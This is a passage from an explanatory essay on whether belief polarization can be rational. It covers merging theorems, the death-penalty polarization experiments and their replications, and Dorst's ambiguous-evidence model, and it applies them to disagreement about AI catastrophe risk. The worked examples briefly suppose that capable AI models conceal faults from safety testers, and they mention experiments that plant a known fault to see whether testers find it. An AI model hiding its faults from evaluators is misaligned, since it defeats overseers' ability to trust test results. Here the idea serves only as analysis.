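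The data support this only modestly. Cook and Lewandowsky compared people who had read the message with people who hadn't, so they did not observe anyone's opinion falling. They also estimated the effect at the far end of the free-market scale from a straight line fitted to the whole sample. The crucial question is whether worldview altered the message's effect on acceptance differently between the countries. The version of the paper in Cook's doctoral thesis gives a p-value of 0.06 for that difference, and 0.04 when the measure is how much of recent climate trends people attributed to humans. Both are close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

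Even a well-fitting network would show only that some set of background beliefs makes the response rational, and critics object that modellers can choose such beliefs to fit almost anything. Still, researchers can test the fitted network's prediction that the people who react against the message are those who actively distrust climate scientists.

### Whether more evidence brings agreement

If Ruth and Dan are right about the pass rates, enough testing would lead them to agree. Their four scenarios imply long-run pass rates of 30%, 60%, 80% and 90%, so after many models were tested, the share that passed would show which scenario they are in. Suppose that models do not conceal faults and no catastrophe is coming, so 80% of models pass. Suppose also that, within each scenario, the models' results are independent of one another.

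| Models tested | Models that pass | Ruth's credence in catastrophe | Dan's credence in catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 80 | 6.6% | 0.007% |
| 200 | 160 | 0.08% | 0.0001% |

After ten tests they are further apart than at the start, because 8 passes out of 10 is nearly as compatible with a pass rate of 90% as with one of 80%. After two hundred, the difference hardly matters in percentage points. (In log odds the gap never closes; it settles at about 3, up from 1.1 before the first test.)

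Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem covers such cases in general. If two people start out agreeing about which events have probability zero, a condition mathematicians call absolute continuity, they must be certain that endless shared evidence will bring them together. In the measure that Nielsen and Stewart use, merging means that the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any event shrinks to zero.

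Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at exactly zero violates the condition about zero probabilities if anyone else puts it higher, and no evidence compatible with both views can change that zero. The few forecasters who answered zero in the 2022 tournament may have meant only that the chance was tiny. Two people also violate the condition, less obviously, if one is certain that the long-run pass rate is 80% and the other is certain that it is 90%. Both give nonzero probability to every finite run of results, so nothing they see can refute either of them. But each gives probability zero to the long-run rate that the other expects, and they never agree.

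Nielsen and Stewart prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a person must be certain that they and the other person will either agree or polarize, but need not be certain of agreement. In some cases, a rational person therefore has to take seriously the possibility that unlimited shared evidence will drive their beliefs apart. How often people satisfy the stronger condition is an empirical question. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on the same problem, argues that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's beliefs, and that these should ideally come from experiments on how people actually think.

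### When nobody knows how reliable the evidence is

Even when people satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, they may agree only about what they will observe. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who want to know which of two states the world is in. They see an endless series of signals but are unsure how often each signal occurs in each state. They will learn the long-run frequency of the signals and agree on it. But if that frequency could have arisen in either state, they can't determine from it which state they are in.

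Ruth and Dan's case changes completely if they are unsure of the pass rates. Suppose they test thousands of models and 85% pass. Suppose also that both now think this rate equally probable under "catastrophe, with concealment" and under "no catastrophe, no concealment", and that it rules out the other two scenarios. Ruth began with 36% on the first of these and 6% on the second, so she ends up 86% confident of catastrophe. Dan began with 0.5% and 85.5%, so he ends up at 0.6%. Both correctly predict that 85% of future models will pass. Further tests will keep confirming that prediction without bringing them closer to agreement about catastrophe.

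Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however clear the signals are in the standard model, adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about them can leave both people nearly certain that they will end up disagreeing significantly. Each can be almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

This happens because the final disagreement depends on how each person weighs frequencies that they had thought very unlikely. In the main example, agreement is fragile if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the two people's uncertainty is small, they nearly agree for a long middle period and may then drift apart again, so agreement over several years doesn't guarantee agreement later. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and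 Opinion Polarisation*, shows that disagreement can also persist because people are uncertain, and disagree, about how biased the public signals are.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with an example about nuclear weapons. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons program. If they find it in every building, they should start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every AI model passed every safety test, even someone who had trusted them might begin to wonder whether the tests could detect anything.

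### Evidence about an event that happens once

For AI catastrophe, the doubtful condition is that people know how the evidence relates to the claim, which is the condition Acemoglu and colleagues relax. Agreement about what is possible is less of a difficulty, since few forecasters give a probability of exactly zero. Weather forecasters can learn how far to trust a falling barometer because storms keep happening. Nobody can compare how often models passed their safety tests in worlds that later suffered an AI catastrophe with how often they passed in worlds that didn't. The figures of 30%, 80%, 90% and 60% in Ruth and Dan's table would therefore have to come from theory and analogy, and people with different theories could reasonably choose different figures.

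The merging theorem does apply in one sense to a one-off event such as a catastrophe by 2100, because any forecasters still alive then will agree on whether it happened. But people have to decide what to do before then, using only indirect evidence, so their disagreement still matters. The two hundred models in the table also provide fewer than two hundred independent tests. A few companies build most of the leading models, often with similar methods, so a tenth model passing may add little evidence to the first nine.

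These problems are less severe for some of the background questions. Researchers can investigate concealment directly, for example by training a known fault into a model and checking whether testers find it. They can repeat such experiments, although people may disagree about whether the results carry over to more capable models.

If Ruth and Dan both became certain that capable models conceal faults, a pass would raise both their estimates, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ruth would go from 40% to 50% and Dan from 5% to 7.3%. If they both became certain of the opposite, a pass would lower Ruth's estimate to 20% and Dan's to 1.9%. In either case, the gap between them in log odds would be the same as before the test. Agreeing on the background question would stop new tests from pushing them apart, but it would not explain why Ruth started at 40% and Dan at 5%.

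## Bayesian rereadings of the classic polarization experiments

The best-known evidence that people polarize irrationally comes from one experiment, reported in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two conflicting studies, and both groups reported becoming more confident of what they already believed. Ross later wrote, with Craig Anderson, that no imaginable normative strategy would produce such a result. Jern and colleagues' analysis of Bayesian networks shows that this claim is too strong, but it doesn't show that the people in the experiment were reasoning well.

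### The death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty, according to Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment. They asked the students whether they favored it, thought it deterred crime and thought the research supported their view. They then picked 48 students with strong and consistent answers, half supporters and half opponents.

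Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read how the researchers had done the study and what critics said about it, rated its quality, and again reported any change in their views.

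The experiment had two main findings, which people often conflate. The first was biased assimilation, the tendency to rate studies that support one's own view as better. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. The second was attitude polarization. By the end, supporters reported shifting an average of 1.5 points in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points against it.

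After seeing only the results, both groups reported moving towards belief in deterrence when the result was favorable and away from it when the result was unfavorable. They began to report shifts in opposite directions only after reading each study's details and criticisms.

### Doubting a study because of its result

As Jern and colleagues point out, Lord and colleagues accepted that biased assimilation can be reasonable when a study contradicts what people have good reason to believe. For example, people may doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer.

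A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks any given study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one does no better than a coin toss. She should then expect a sound study to find no deterrence only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for an unsound one. Her credence that a study is sound should therefore fall to 34% if it finds no deterrence and rise to 60% if it finds deterrence. So she should rate a study that agrees with her as better before she knows anything about its methods.

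But she should not become more confident of deterrence. The two studies have likelihood ratios of 7/3 and 3/7, which cancel out and leave her at 80%. So biased assimilation can be rational without producing polarization.

Lord and colleagues used the word "sin" for a further step their subjects took, which was to discount a study because it conflicted with their belief and then use the discounted evidence to strengthen that belief. If the supporter treated 34% and 60% as independent assessments of the studies and then updated on the studies' results, she would count her prior twice and end up at 87%.

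### Can mixed evidence polarize without double counting?

Jern and colleagues offer two ways it could have done so here. One works like their example of the conflicting election polls, with the strength of the deterrent effect in place of the candidates. Someone who thinks a very strong effect is likely and a very weak one is unlikely will treat a study reporting a very weak effect as noise.

The other assumes that researchers tend to find what they expect to find. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but 20% confident that most experts think it does. If the experts are right, 90% of studies support the truth. If they are wrong, their bias offsets the evidence, and studies come out evenly split. A pair of conflicting studies is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, her credence in deterrence rises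 from 80% to 88%. Bob starts out 20% confident in deterrence and 80% confident that most experts believe in it, and the same studies lower his credence in deterrence to 12%.

This reasoning is valid, but it fits the experiment badly. Lord and colleagues chose students who gave consistent answers, including on whether the research supported their view, so most of them presumably thought it did. If Alice were 80% confident that the experts agreed with her, the same calculation would lower her credence in deterrence from 80% to 69%. The model also predicts that belief in deterrence would weaken among supporters who read the unfavorable study second, but it strengthened slightly. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but note that the 1979 paper reported no measure of variance, so it could be due to chance.

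### Why whole groups might move apart

Two people who update in opposite directions can as easily move closer together as further apart, so a rational explanation of the experiments has to account for why opposing groups would systematically move apart. Benoît and Dubra's *Apparent Bias* (2019) addresses this problem, using a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous as its main illustration.

Plous divided his subjects by whether they thought nuclear deterrence made the United States safer. They all read about a real incident in which a false alarm put American forces on heightened readiness for nuclear war, until officials recognized the error three minutes later. Supporters of deterrence became more confident that it was safe, and opponents became more confident that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues describe a similar result for supporters and opponents of nuclear power who read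 about a safely contained breakdown.

When safeguards catch a malfunction, people can reasonably disagree about which of the two is more important. Plous inferred bias because the people impressed by the safeguards mostly supported deterrence already. Benoît and Dubra reply that most of the subjects already knew about the incident. Those who cared most about safeguards would have found it reassuring and arrived at the experiment as supporters of deterrence, while those who cared most about malfunctions would have arrived as opponents. More details of the same kind would then strengthen each group's existing view.

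Their worked example concerns the death penalty. If states adopt it because murder is about to rise, then finding that murder rose in one state and fell in another is evidence of deterrence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.26. If states adopt it for unrelated political reasons, the same finding is weak evidence against deterrence, with a ratio of 0.91. Two people both start out 50% confident that the death penalty deters murder, but one assigns a probability of about 17% to the first explanation of why states adopt it, and the other assigns about 1%.

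| | First person's credence in deterrence | Second person's credence in deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any study | 50% | 50% |
| After one mixed study | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| After two mixed studies | 53.0% | 46.2% |

The first study leads people who disagree about state politics to disagree slightly about deterrence, and the second widens that disagreement. The shifts are small but systematic. Among people who have seen the first study, everyone above 48.5% moves up after the second and everyone below moves down.

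Benoît and Dubra prove that a population polarizes in this way only if the new evidence resembles the evidence on which people formed their opinions. Unfamiliar evidence may divide particular pairs of people, but its effects should not correlate with their initial views. The model also implies that experts are especially prone to polarization if they know the same literature but disagree about how to interpret it. Many of the people who disagree about AI risk could fit this description.

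The evidence for this theory is suggestive at best. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in self-reported change on the death penalty but not on affirmative action, where they thought the arguments might have been less familiar to their subjects. Plous asked his subjects whether the breakdown or the working safeguards mattered more, and their answers matched the direction their views had moved. But the question concerned an incident they had read about in the experiment, so some may have chosen the answer that suited their conclusion. Benoît and Dubra caution that none of these experiments was designed to test their theory.

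### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome studies

Another explanation starts with the finding by Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. In *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly says his 2008 paper explored whether the mechanisms behind polarization might be rational. On his account, someone who examines an unwelcome study closely may find a real flaw in it, or another explanation of its result. That discovery is additional evidence, which someone who only skimmed the study lacks, so two people given the same two studies can end up with different evidence.

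The supporter who was at 80% after two conflicting studies gives the unfavorable one a 26% chance of being sound. If a close check would always reveal whether it is, she has a 74% chance of finding a flaw, which would raise her credence in deterrence to 90%, and a 26% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 51%. Her expected credence after checking is still 80%, as Reflection requires. But if the study is flawed, every supporter who checks it will move to 90%. If the favorable study is flawed too, every opponent who starts at 20% and checks only that one will move to 10%.

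This explanation fits the timing in the 1979 experiment, where the groups' views diverged once they had read the details. But it works only if the scrutiny could have vindicated the study. Someone who would have found fault with any unwelcome study learns little from finding fault with this one. Edwards and Smith show that people produce more objections to arguments they dislike, but this doesn't establish whether the objections are good.

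### Experiments that supply the background beliefs

In all these rereadings, the theorist has to guess what subjects believed beforehand. Jern and colleagues avoided this in their own experiment by giving participants the prior beliefs. They asked 417 people online to diagnose an imaginary patient who had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was, and one class was more probable than the other. Participants then saw two conflicting test results.

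In the polarization condition, one test indicated the most common disease in the favored class and the other indicated a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would mostly dismiss the second result and become more certain of the favored class. In the moderation condition, the tests indicated different diseases, and a Bayesian would become less certain. In the control condition, each test indicated a different class but no specific disease, so the results should have cancelled out.

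When participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% in the control condition. Without that question, the most common response in the polarization condition was to become *less* certain, though the share who became more certain was still higher than in the control condition. The background information therefore influenced people in the right direction, but many didn't respond as a Bayesian would.

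Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the task with 314 people and also measured how far their beliefs moved. In the polarization condition, an ideal Bayesian who accepted the chart would go from 65% to 83%. In that condition, 45% of participants became more certain, compared with 31% in the control condition, but the average change in certainty was not detectably different. A second study, with 1,206 people and new cover stories, found the same pattern. In some of those stories, one answer would have meant higher taxes for the participant, but this had no detectable effect on how people updated overall. The best-fitting model assumed a reasoner who can keep only two hypotheses in mind at once.

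In these experiments, people polarized less than they rationally should have. The tasks were artificial, and people may behave differently with opinions they have held for years. Still, the result counts against the assumption that departures from Bayesian reasoning always drive people apart.

### Replications

When Guess and Coppock gave the 1979 materials to 118 people online, biased assimilation was about as strong as in the original study. The self-reported shifts were larger. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points in favor of it, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against it.

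The polarization disappears when researchers ask people for their opinion before and after showing them the evidence and calculate the change themselves. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that used this measure has found attitude polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after mixed evidence, but not often. It isn't clear why people report shifts that the direct measure doesn't detect. Perhaps some of them, when asked how their opinion has changed, say which side they are on instead.

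The original experiment also had no comparison group. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018), the larger project that includes the replication, randomly assigned people to read different pairs of death-penalty studies. It had 686 participants, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections that doesn't change the conclusions. Two favorable studies raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with two unfavorable ones, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. In both groups, people who read a mixed pair ended up about 0.3 points more confident of deterrence than those who read two inconclusive studies. This difference was statistically significant only among opponents, whom the mixed evidence moved slightly towards the other side.

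Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people, and on the minimum wage. Across all three topics, 23 of their 24 estimates showed opinions moving in the direction of the evidence, 11 of them significantly. These are averages, so a minority could have moved the other way, but they make it unlikely that most people respond to unwelcome evidence by moving further from it.

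Biased assimilation combined with roughly parallel updating is the finding that has held up best. The simple calculation about sound and unsound studies predicts this pattern without assuming that people also disagree about a second question. The more elaborate models may still explain polarization where it does occur, perhaps including Plous's results. For the death penalty, though, they seem to explain a pattern found mainly in people's own reports of how their views changed.

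The rereadings also don't show that the original subjects were rational. Jern and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out their explanations in advance, which is enough to show that polarization alone doesn't imply irrationality. To test whether the students were rational, Lord and colleagues would have had to measure each student's relevant background beliefs beforehand and check whether the shift matched them. Without those measurements, a student who counted her prior twice looks much the same as one who found a real flaw in the other side's study.

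## Ambiguous evidence and predictable polarization

In standard Bayesian explanations of polarization, people satisfy Reflection, so people like Ruth and Dan can't expect their own opinions to drift in a particular direction. Dorst thinks that people can often tell which way their own opinions will go, and that the standard explanations miss this important feature of real polarization. In *Rational Polarization* (2023) he tries to show that such predictable drift can be rational.

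### Foreseeing one's own shift

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict which view he would come to hold at each. But choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction. In another, more everyday example from Dorst, someone who spends an hour looking up the causes of an odd symptom can expect to end the hour more worried.

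In a later post, Dorst argues that political sorting makes such violations of Reflection very common. In his example, Nathan has no political opinions yet. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. If he treats the questions as unrelated, he is also 50% confident that the two claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics come to accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance of becoming 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming 70% confident that both are false. Then he expects his credence that the claims are either both true or both false to rise from 50% to at least 56%.

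Nathan could reply that the pattern is a hint that the claims are connected, perhaps because one party is right more often. Dorst answers with a more general proof, which assumes that Nathan doesn't expect the covariance between the claims (roughly, how strongly he links them) to fall. Dorst thinks this assumption is obvious, but it can easily be false. Suppose Nathan starts out 75% confident that the claims are either both true or both false, with 37.5% on each possibility. He expects to end up with 70% on one possibility and 5% on the other, but he doesn't know which will get the 70%. Either way, he will still be 75% confident that the claims are both true or both false, so his opinions become sorted without violating Reflection. The covariance falls from 0.125 to about 0.02, because someone who is already fairly sure about both claims learns little about one from the other.

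So sorting alone doesn't prove that people violate Reflection. Cohen's case is harder to explain away, but it concerns how people's opinions actually change, so a standard Bayesian can accept it and conclude that Cohen was irrational. Dorst's theory is meant to show that this conclusion doesn't follow.

### Doubt about what is rational

Ambiguous evidence makes it rational to doubt whether you have responded to it correctly, even when you know what your opinion is. For example, you may know that you are 40% confident of something and wonder whether you should be 60% confident. Standard models rule out this doubt because they assume that a rational person always knows exactly what she has learned.

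Dorst's simplest example has two possibilities, a good case and a bad case, each 50% likely. In the good case, you learn that you are in it and become certain. In the bad case, you learn nothing and stay at 50%. This update never makes you less accurate and sometimes makes you more accurate, but your expected credence in the good case is 75%, up from 50%.

A standard Bayesian will object that in the bad case you learned that the good news didn't come, so your confidence should have dropped to zero. Dorst replies that this objection assumes you can always tell whether you have learned something.

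Dorst's test for a rational update, that you expect it to make neither your accuracy nor any of your decisions worse, also rules out a fixed set of bets, before and after it, on which you are sure to lose. Two of his theorems connect the test to Reflection:

- Theorem 3.1: if rational people are always certain what the rational opinions are, an update passes the test exactly when it obeys Reflection.
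- Theorem 3.2: if the rational opinions after an update are ambiguous, but the update still passes the test, Reflection fails.

Anyone who expects her opinion to drift must also expect the drift to harm her accuracy or her decisions in some respect, unless her evidence is ambiguous.

### The word search

Haley is about to see a string of letters with some blanks, such as P_A_ET (which PLANET fits), and will have seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. A word fits if a fair coin landed heads, and none does if it landed tails. So she starts out 50% confident that a word fits, and she thinks that if one does, she has a 50% chance of finding it.

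On the standard view, she learns only whether she found a word. If she did, she should be certain there is one. If she didn't, which happens in three-quarters of searches, her credence should fall to 1/3, because a third of those strings have a word. Dorst thinks she can also pick up on whether a string looks like a word, without being sure that it does. In his model, her credence should be 2/3 if she has missed a word.

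| What happens | Chance | Credence in a word, standard model | Credence in a word, Dorst's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The average of 7/12, or about 58%, violates Reflection, but Dorst's update is more accurate than the standard one. Measured by squared distance from the truth, Haley's expected error is 0.25 before the search, 0.17 after the standard update and 0.08 after Dorst's. With Dorst's update, her credence moves towards the truth in every row, but it moves further on average when there is a word than when there isn't, so her average credence goes up.

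Thomas plays with the rule reversed, so he sees a string with a word in it only if the coin lands tails. His credence in heads should average 5/12. Both players can predict this split before the coin lands.

### Does this happen to real people?

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant gave credences about four coin tosses. Some did word searches under Haley's rule and others did them under Thomas's. Two further groups saw marbles drawn from urns. For one, heads meant an urn with one black marble out of two, and tails meant an urn with none. A black marble shows for certain how the coin landed, and any other marble is weak evidence for the opposite result, but everyone can work out how weak. If people drift only because they underreact to weak evidence, the urns should produce the same drift as the word searches.

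| | Heads easier to recognize | Tails easier to recognize | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average credence in heads, word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 |
| Average credence in heads, urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 |

The word-search gap is large, at 1.57 standard deviations, when each person's answers are averaged over four tosses, which removes much of the noise. In Dorst's preregistered analysis, which pooled single answers, it is 0.70. The word searches polarized people more than the urns did, and this interaction effect was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 7 to 23 points. People under Haley's rule were not significantly more confident of heads than their counterparts with urns, so one of Dorst's six main predictions was not confirmed.

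The results are much less clear for the row of the table where the two models differ. If Dorst is right, people who miss a word should be more confident that there is one than people looking at a string that has none. Among those who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, not a significant difference. Many people who claimed to have found a word were far from certain of it, so Dorst tried treating people as having found a word only if they reported 100% confidence. The averages for everyone else were then 52% and 45%, a significant difference. But he hadn't planned this change in advance, and it counts people who found the right word but were only 90% sure of it as having missed it, which could produce the difference by itself.

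A mistake by participants could also explain the main result. People who underestimate how good they are at finding words will treat a failed search as weaker evidence than it is. The urns don't rule this out, because participants could calculate the odds there. So the experiment is decent evidence that this kind of task makes opinions drift, but not that the drift is rational. Dorst claims that he could foresee the participants' drift, but he doesn't claim that they could foresee it themselves.

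### From a small drift to a large one

An average rise of eight points is much smaller than the substantial shift Cohen could confidently predict. Dorst calls the small shift "expectable" and reserves "predictable" for the large one. To get from a small shift to a large one, he has Haley do many searches, each with its own coin, and asks how confident she becomes that more than half the coins landed heads.

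His original test rules this out. If Haley trusted her later self on everything and were 90% sure that she would end up 90% confident of this, she would already have to be at least 81% confident, but she starts near 50%.

Dorst therefore weakens the test, requiring an update to pass it only on the questions a person should care about. He points out that anyone who might forget anything fails the original version, even though it isn't irrational to forget what you ate last Tuesday. Haley should care about how the coins landed and how her searches went, but not about the letters. So after each search she forgets the string and keeps her opinion. Before forgetting, she was unsure whether 1/3 or 2/3 was the right response. Afterwards she has nothing left to reassess, so it is rational to keep the opinion she has. With that doubt gone, she can again expect the next search to make her more accurate.

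Theorem 5.1 shows that Haley can start out 50% confident that most of the coins landed heads, know that every step passes the weaker test, and still expect to become almost certain that most landed heads. Given enough searches, she can be as confident as you like in that prediction.

In a typical run of 100 searches, she finds 25 words, misses 25, and sees 50 strings with no word. Her credences then add up to an expected total of about 58 heads, so she is about 97% confident that more than half the coins landed heads, although exactly half did.

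Haley could avoid this mistake by counting. She found 25 words and knows that she finds about half of them, so there are probably about 25 more among the other 75 strings. That makes about 50 heads in total, and a credence of about 45% that more than half landed heads. Dorst replies that she doesn't know which of her credences to lower, and should expect lowering any one of them to make her less accurate. This may be right about each individual toss, but counting gives her a better answer about the total, which she is also supposed to care about.

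Dorst accepts that some readers will allow expectable polarization but not predictable polarization. He also conjectures that predictable polarization would be impossible if updates had to pass the test for questions about what the rational opinions are, as well as for questions about how the coins landed. His case for the large drift is much weaker than his case for the small one.

### Confirmation bias and group discussion

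Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word. If you find one, you know how to interpret it, but if you don't, you may wonder whether you missed something. According to Dorst, Thomas Kelly thinks that scrutinizing unwelcome studies more closely can justify polarization only in people who don't realize they are being selective. Someone who knows she checks only unwelcome studies should expect any flaws she finds to be in those studies.

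Dorst disagrees, because failing to find a flaw in a study is ambiguous evidence. In his example, a person who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study suggesting that they do, and thinks the study is as likely as not to have a flaw. Her rational credence falls on average to 24.2%. The average change is tiny, but it is in the same direction each time she examines a study on that side.

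She also has a reason to keep choosing that side. People tend to be better at spotting flaws in arguments they disagree with, so she can expect to learn more by examining those. In Dorst's simulation, everyone started out 50% confident in a claim and repeatedly chose between two conflicting studies, examining whichever would improve their accuracy more. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. With 100 simulated people in each group, the first group's average confidence ended at about 60% and the second's at about 39%.

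Dorst treats group discussion similarly. People who mostly hear arguments for one side tend to move towards it, even if they know the selection is one-sided. He suggests that good arguments are easier to recognize as good than bad ones are to recognize as bad, since some fallacies are tempting. For example, someone told that Jack has a gun every weekend and that it was Monday might conclude that he didn't have one, though he might also carry it on Mondays. In a simulation, a group that heard 100 arguments for a claim ended up about 65% confident in it, while a group that heard 100 arguments against it ended up about 33% confident. The drift disappeared among simulated people who scrutinized every argument and never missed a flaw.

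In these simulations, the asymmetry is enough to polarize people who are trying to be accurate. The simulations don't show that real arguments have this asymmetry, and Dorst calls the model of group discussion speculative.

### Bets and failed searches

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post, defends the standard treatment of the word search. On that view, failing to find a word is evidence, and so is any feeling that the string looks like a word. Someone with prior beliefs about everything she might notice can condition on what she does notice, which leaves no ambiguity. If people can't do this, the drift in their beliefs is a sign of human limitation, not rationality.

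Dorst agrees that a failed search is evidence. But when someone stuck on _E_RT hears the answer, "heart", she may well feel that she should have seen it. Because she already knew the word, Dorst thinks what she knew supported a higher credence than she had that the string could be completed. He also thinks she couldn't have become certain of this at the time, however long she reflected.

His model depends heavily on this last point. In the table, 2/3 is the right credence only when there is a word. If Haley could tell that 2/3 was right, she could deduce that there was a word and raise her credence to 100%. Dorst says that she can respond to a hint without knowing that she has received it, much as someone can be humble without knowing it. He also proves that the drift occurs in a wide class of similar models, so it doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Still, anyone who thinks that rational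 people can always work out what their evidence supports will reject all of these models. Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst's, instead treats the drift as a reason to deny that evidence can be ambiguous.

Another objection is that Haley would agree to bets on which she expects to lose money. Suppose that before the search she sells a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She also agrees to sell a ticket after the search that pays $1 if it landed tails, at whatever price is then rational. That price averages about 42 cents, so she expects to collect about 92 cents for two tickets that will together pay out exactly $1.

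Dorst's protection against sure losses covers only bets with terms set in advance, but the rational price of this bet depends on the answer. It is 67 cents if there is no word and 33 cents if Haley has missed one, so anyone who quoted it would be telling her which is true. The bet therefore doesn't refute Dorst, but it does show how strange Haley's position is. Before the search, she thinks her later credence will be more accurate than her present one and also, on average, too high. Both can be true, just as a bathroom scale that always reads half a kilo heavy is more accurate than one that is right on average but often wrong by five kilos. But the owner of the first scale would subtract half a kilo, and it is fair to ask why Haley can't make a similar correction, at least after many searches.

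Dorst has since described, in *Ideological Bayesians* (2024), how limited attention can lead to predictable polarization. In one example, a man makes a comment that is both insightful and aggressive. His fans tend to notice only the insight and his critics only the aggression, so each side updates on a different part of the same comment.

### Evidence stored as interpreted

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, also connect polarization with unclear evidence and forgetting, but they assume people are less rational. In their model, some signals favor A, some favor B, and some are open to interpretation and favor neither. When a person receives an unclear signal, she immediately uses her existing beliefs to decide which side it supports, and she remembers only that interpretation.

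In their example, two people start out 75% and 25% confident of A. They see the same signals in the same order: three clear ones for A, two clear ones for B and five unclear ones. If they ignored the unclear signals, they would end up at 86% and 40%. Instead, the first person counts all five as evidence for A and reaches 99.5%, while the second counts them as evidence for B and falls to 2%. The clear signals are right two-thirds of the time. With that accuracy, the two can stay polarized forever if more than a quarter of all signals are unclear.

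Here each person's prior becomes part of her evidence, which is the same double counting that Lord and colleagues objected to. Fryer and colleagues describe it as bounded rationality. Someone who has to act on each signal immediately, and cares little about the long run, has little room to do better. A more patient person should interpret unclear signals at random until she has learned more. As Dorst points out, people in models like this one lose information about the question on which they polarize, whereas Haley forgets only the letters.

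Fryer and colleagues also had 608 people read research summaries on climate change and the death penalty. People with opposite extreme priors differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. More than half the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics. This is weak evidence of polarization because, with two topics, random variation in people's answers could easily produce the same result.

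### Looking for failures and looking for flaws

Dorst's examples are political, and applying his model to AI risk is conjecture. It is worth trying because the model could explain how people who start with similar estimates come to hold very different ones, which differences in background beliefs leave unexplained.

A safety researcher might learn to look for ways safeguards could fail. If she finds one, the evidence is clear. If she doesn't, the safeguard may be sound, or a more capable system may find what she missed. A skeptical forecaster might learn to look for flaws in speculative arguments, including arguments that safeguards will fail. He can dismiss an argument when he finds a flaw, but when he doesn't, the argument may be good or may have a flaw he missed.

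Suppose the researcher and the forecaster consider the same 20 safeguards, of which 10 would fail, and their searches work like Haley's and Thomas's. Both start 41% confident that more than half would fail. In a typical run, the researcher ends up at 74% and the forecaster at 12%, although each has become more accurate about the individual safeguards. If something like this happens in practice, a student choosing between a safety team and a forecasting group is in much the same position as Cohen.

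The conjecture is more plausible in the AI debate because nobody can yet reveal whether an argument about systems that don't exist is right. In a word search, by contrast, someone eventually reveals the answer, so people can learn how much a failed search should count.

Other features count against it. The drift becomes large only when people add up many small judgements and forget the details, but researchers publish their arguments and can reread them. Someone whose estimate depends mainly on two or three cruxes can probably remember and explain her reasons. The simulated drifts are also small compared with the real disagreement. In base-10 log odds, Dorst's simulated groups ended up about 0.4 apart after choosing which studies to examine and about 0.6 apart after hearing one-sided arguments. The medians of the superforecasters and the safety leaders were about 1.9 apart, though they answered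 different questions. Stronger arguments or a longer series of them would move the simulated groups further apart, but nobody has measured how ambiguous the arguments about AI risk are, or how much better each side is at finding the flaws it looks for.

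## Trust in sources and in colleagues

Nobody can check every experiment and argument about AI risk, so people also rely on others' reports and have to decide whom to believe. Those decisions can polarize people too, because a report changes both their beliefs and how much they trust its source.

### Updating belief and trust together

Suppose a source either tells the truth or answers at random, and Nora and Sam both think there is a 70% chance that it is truthful. Nora is 90% confident of some claim H, and Sam is 10% confident. The source then reports that H is true.

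| | Nora | Sam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in H before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Credence in H after the report | 98% | 39% |
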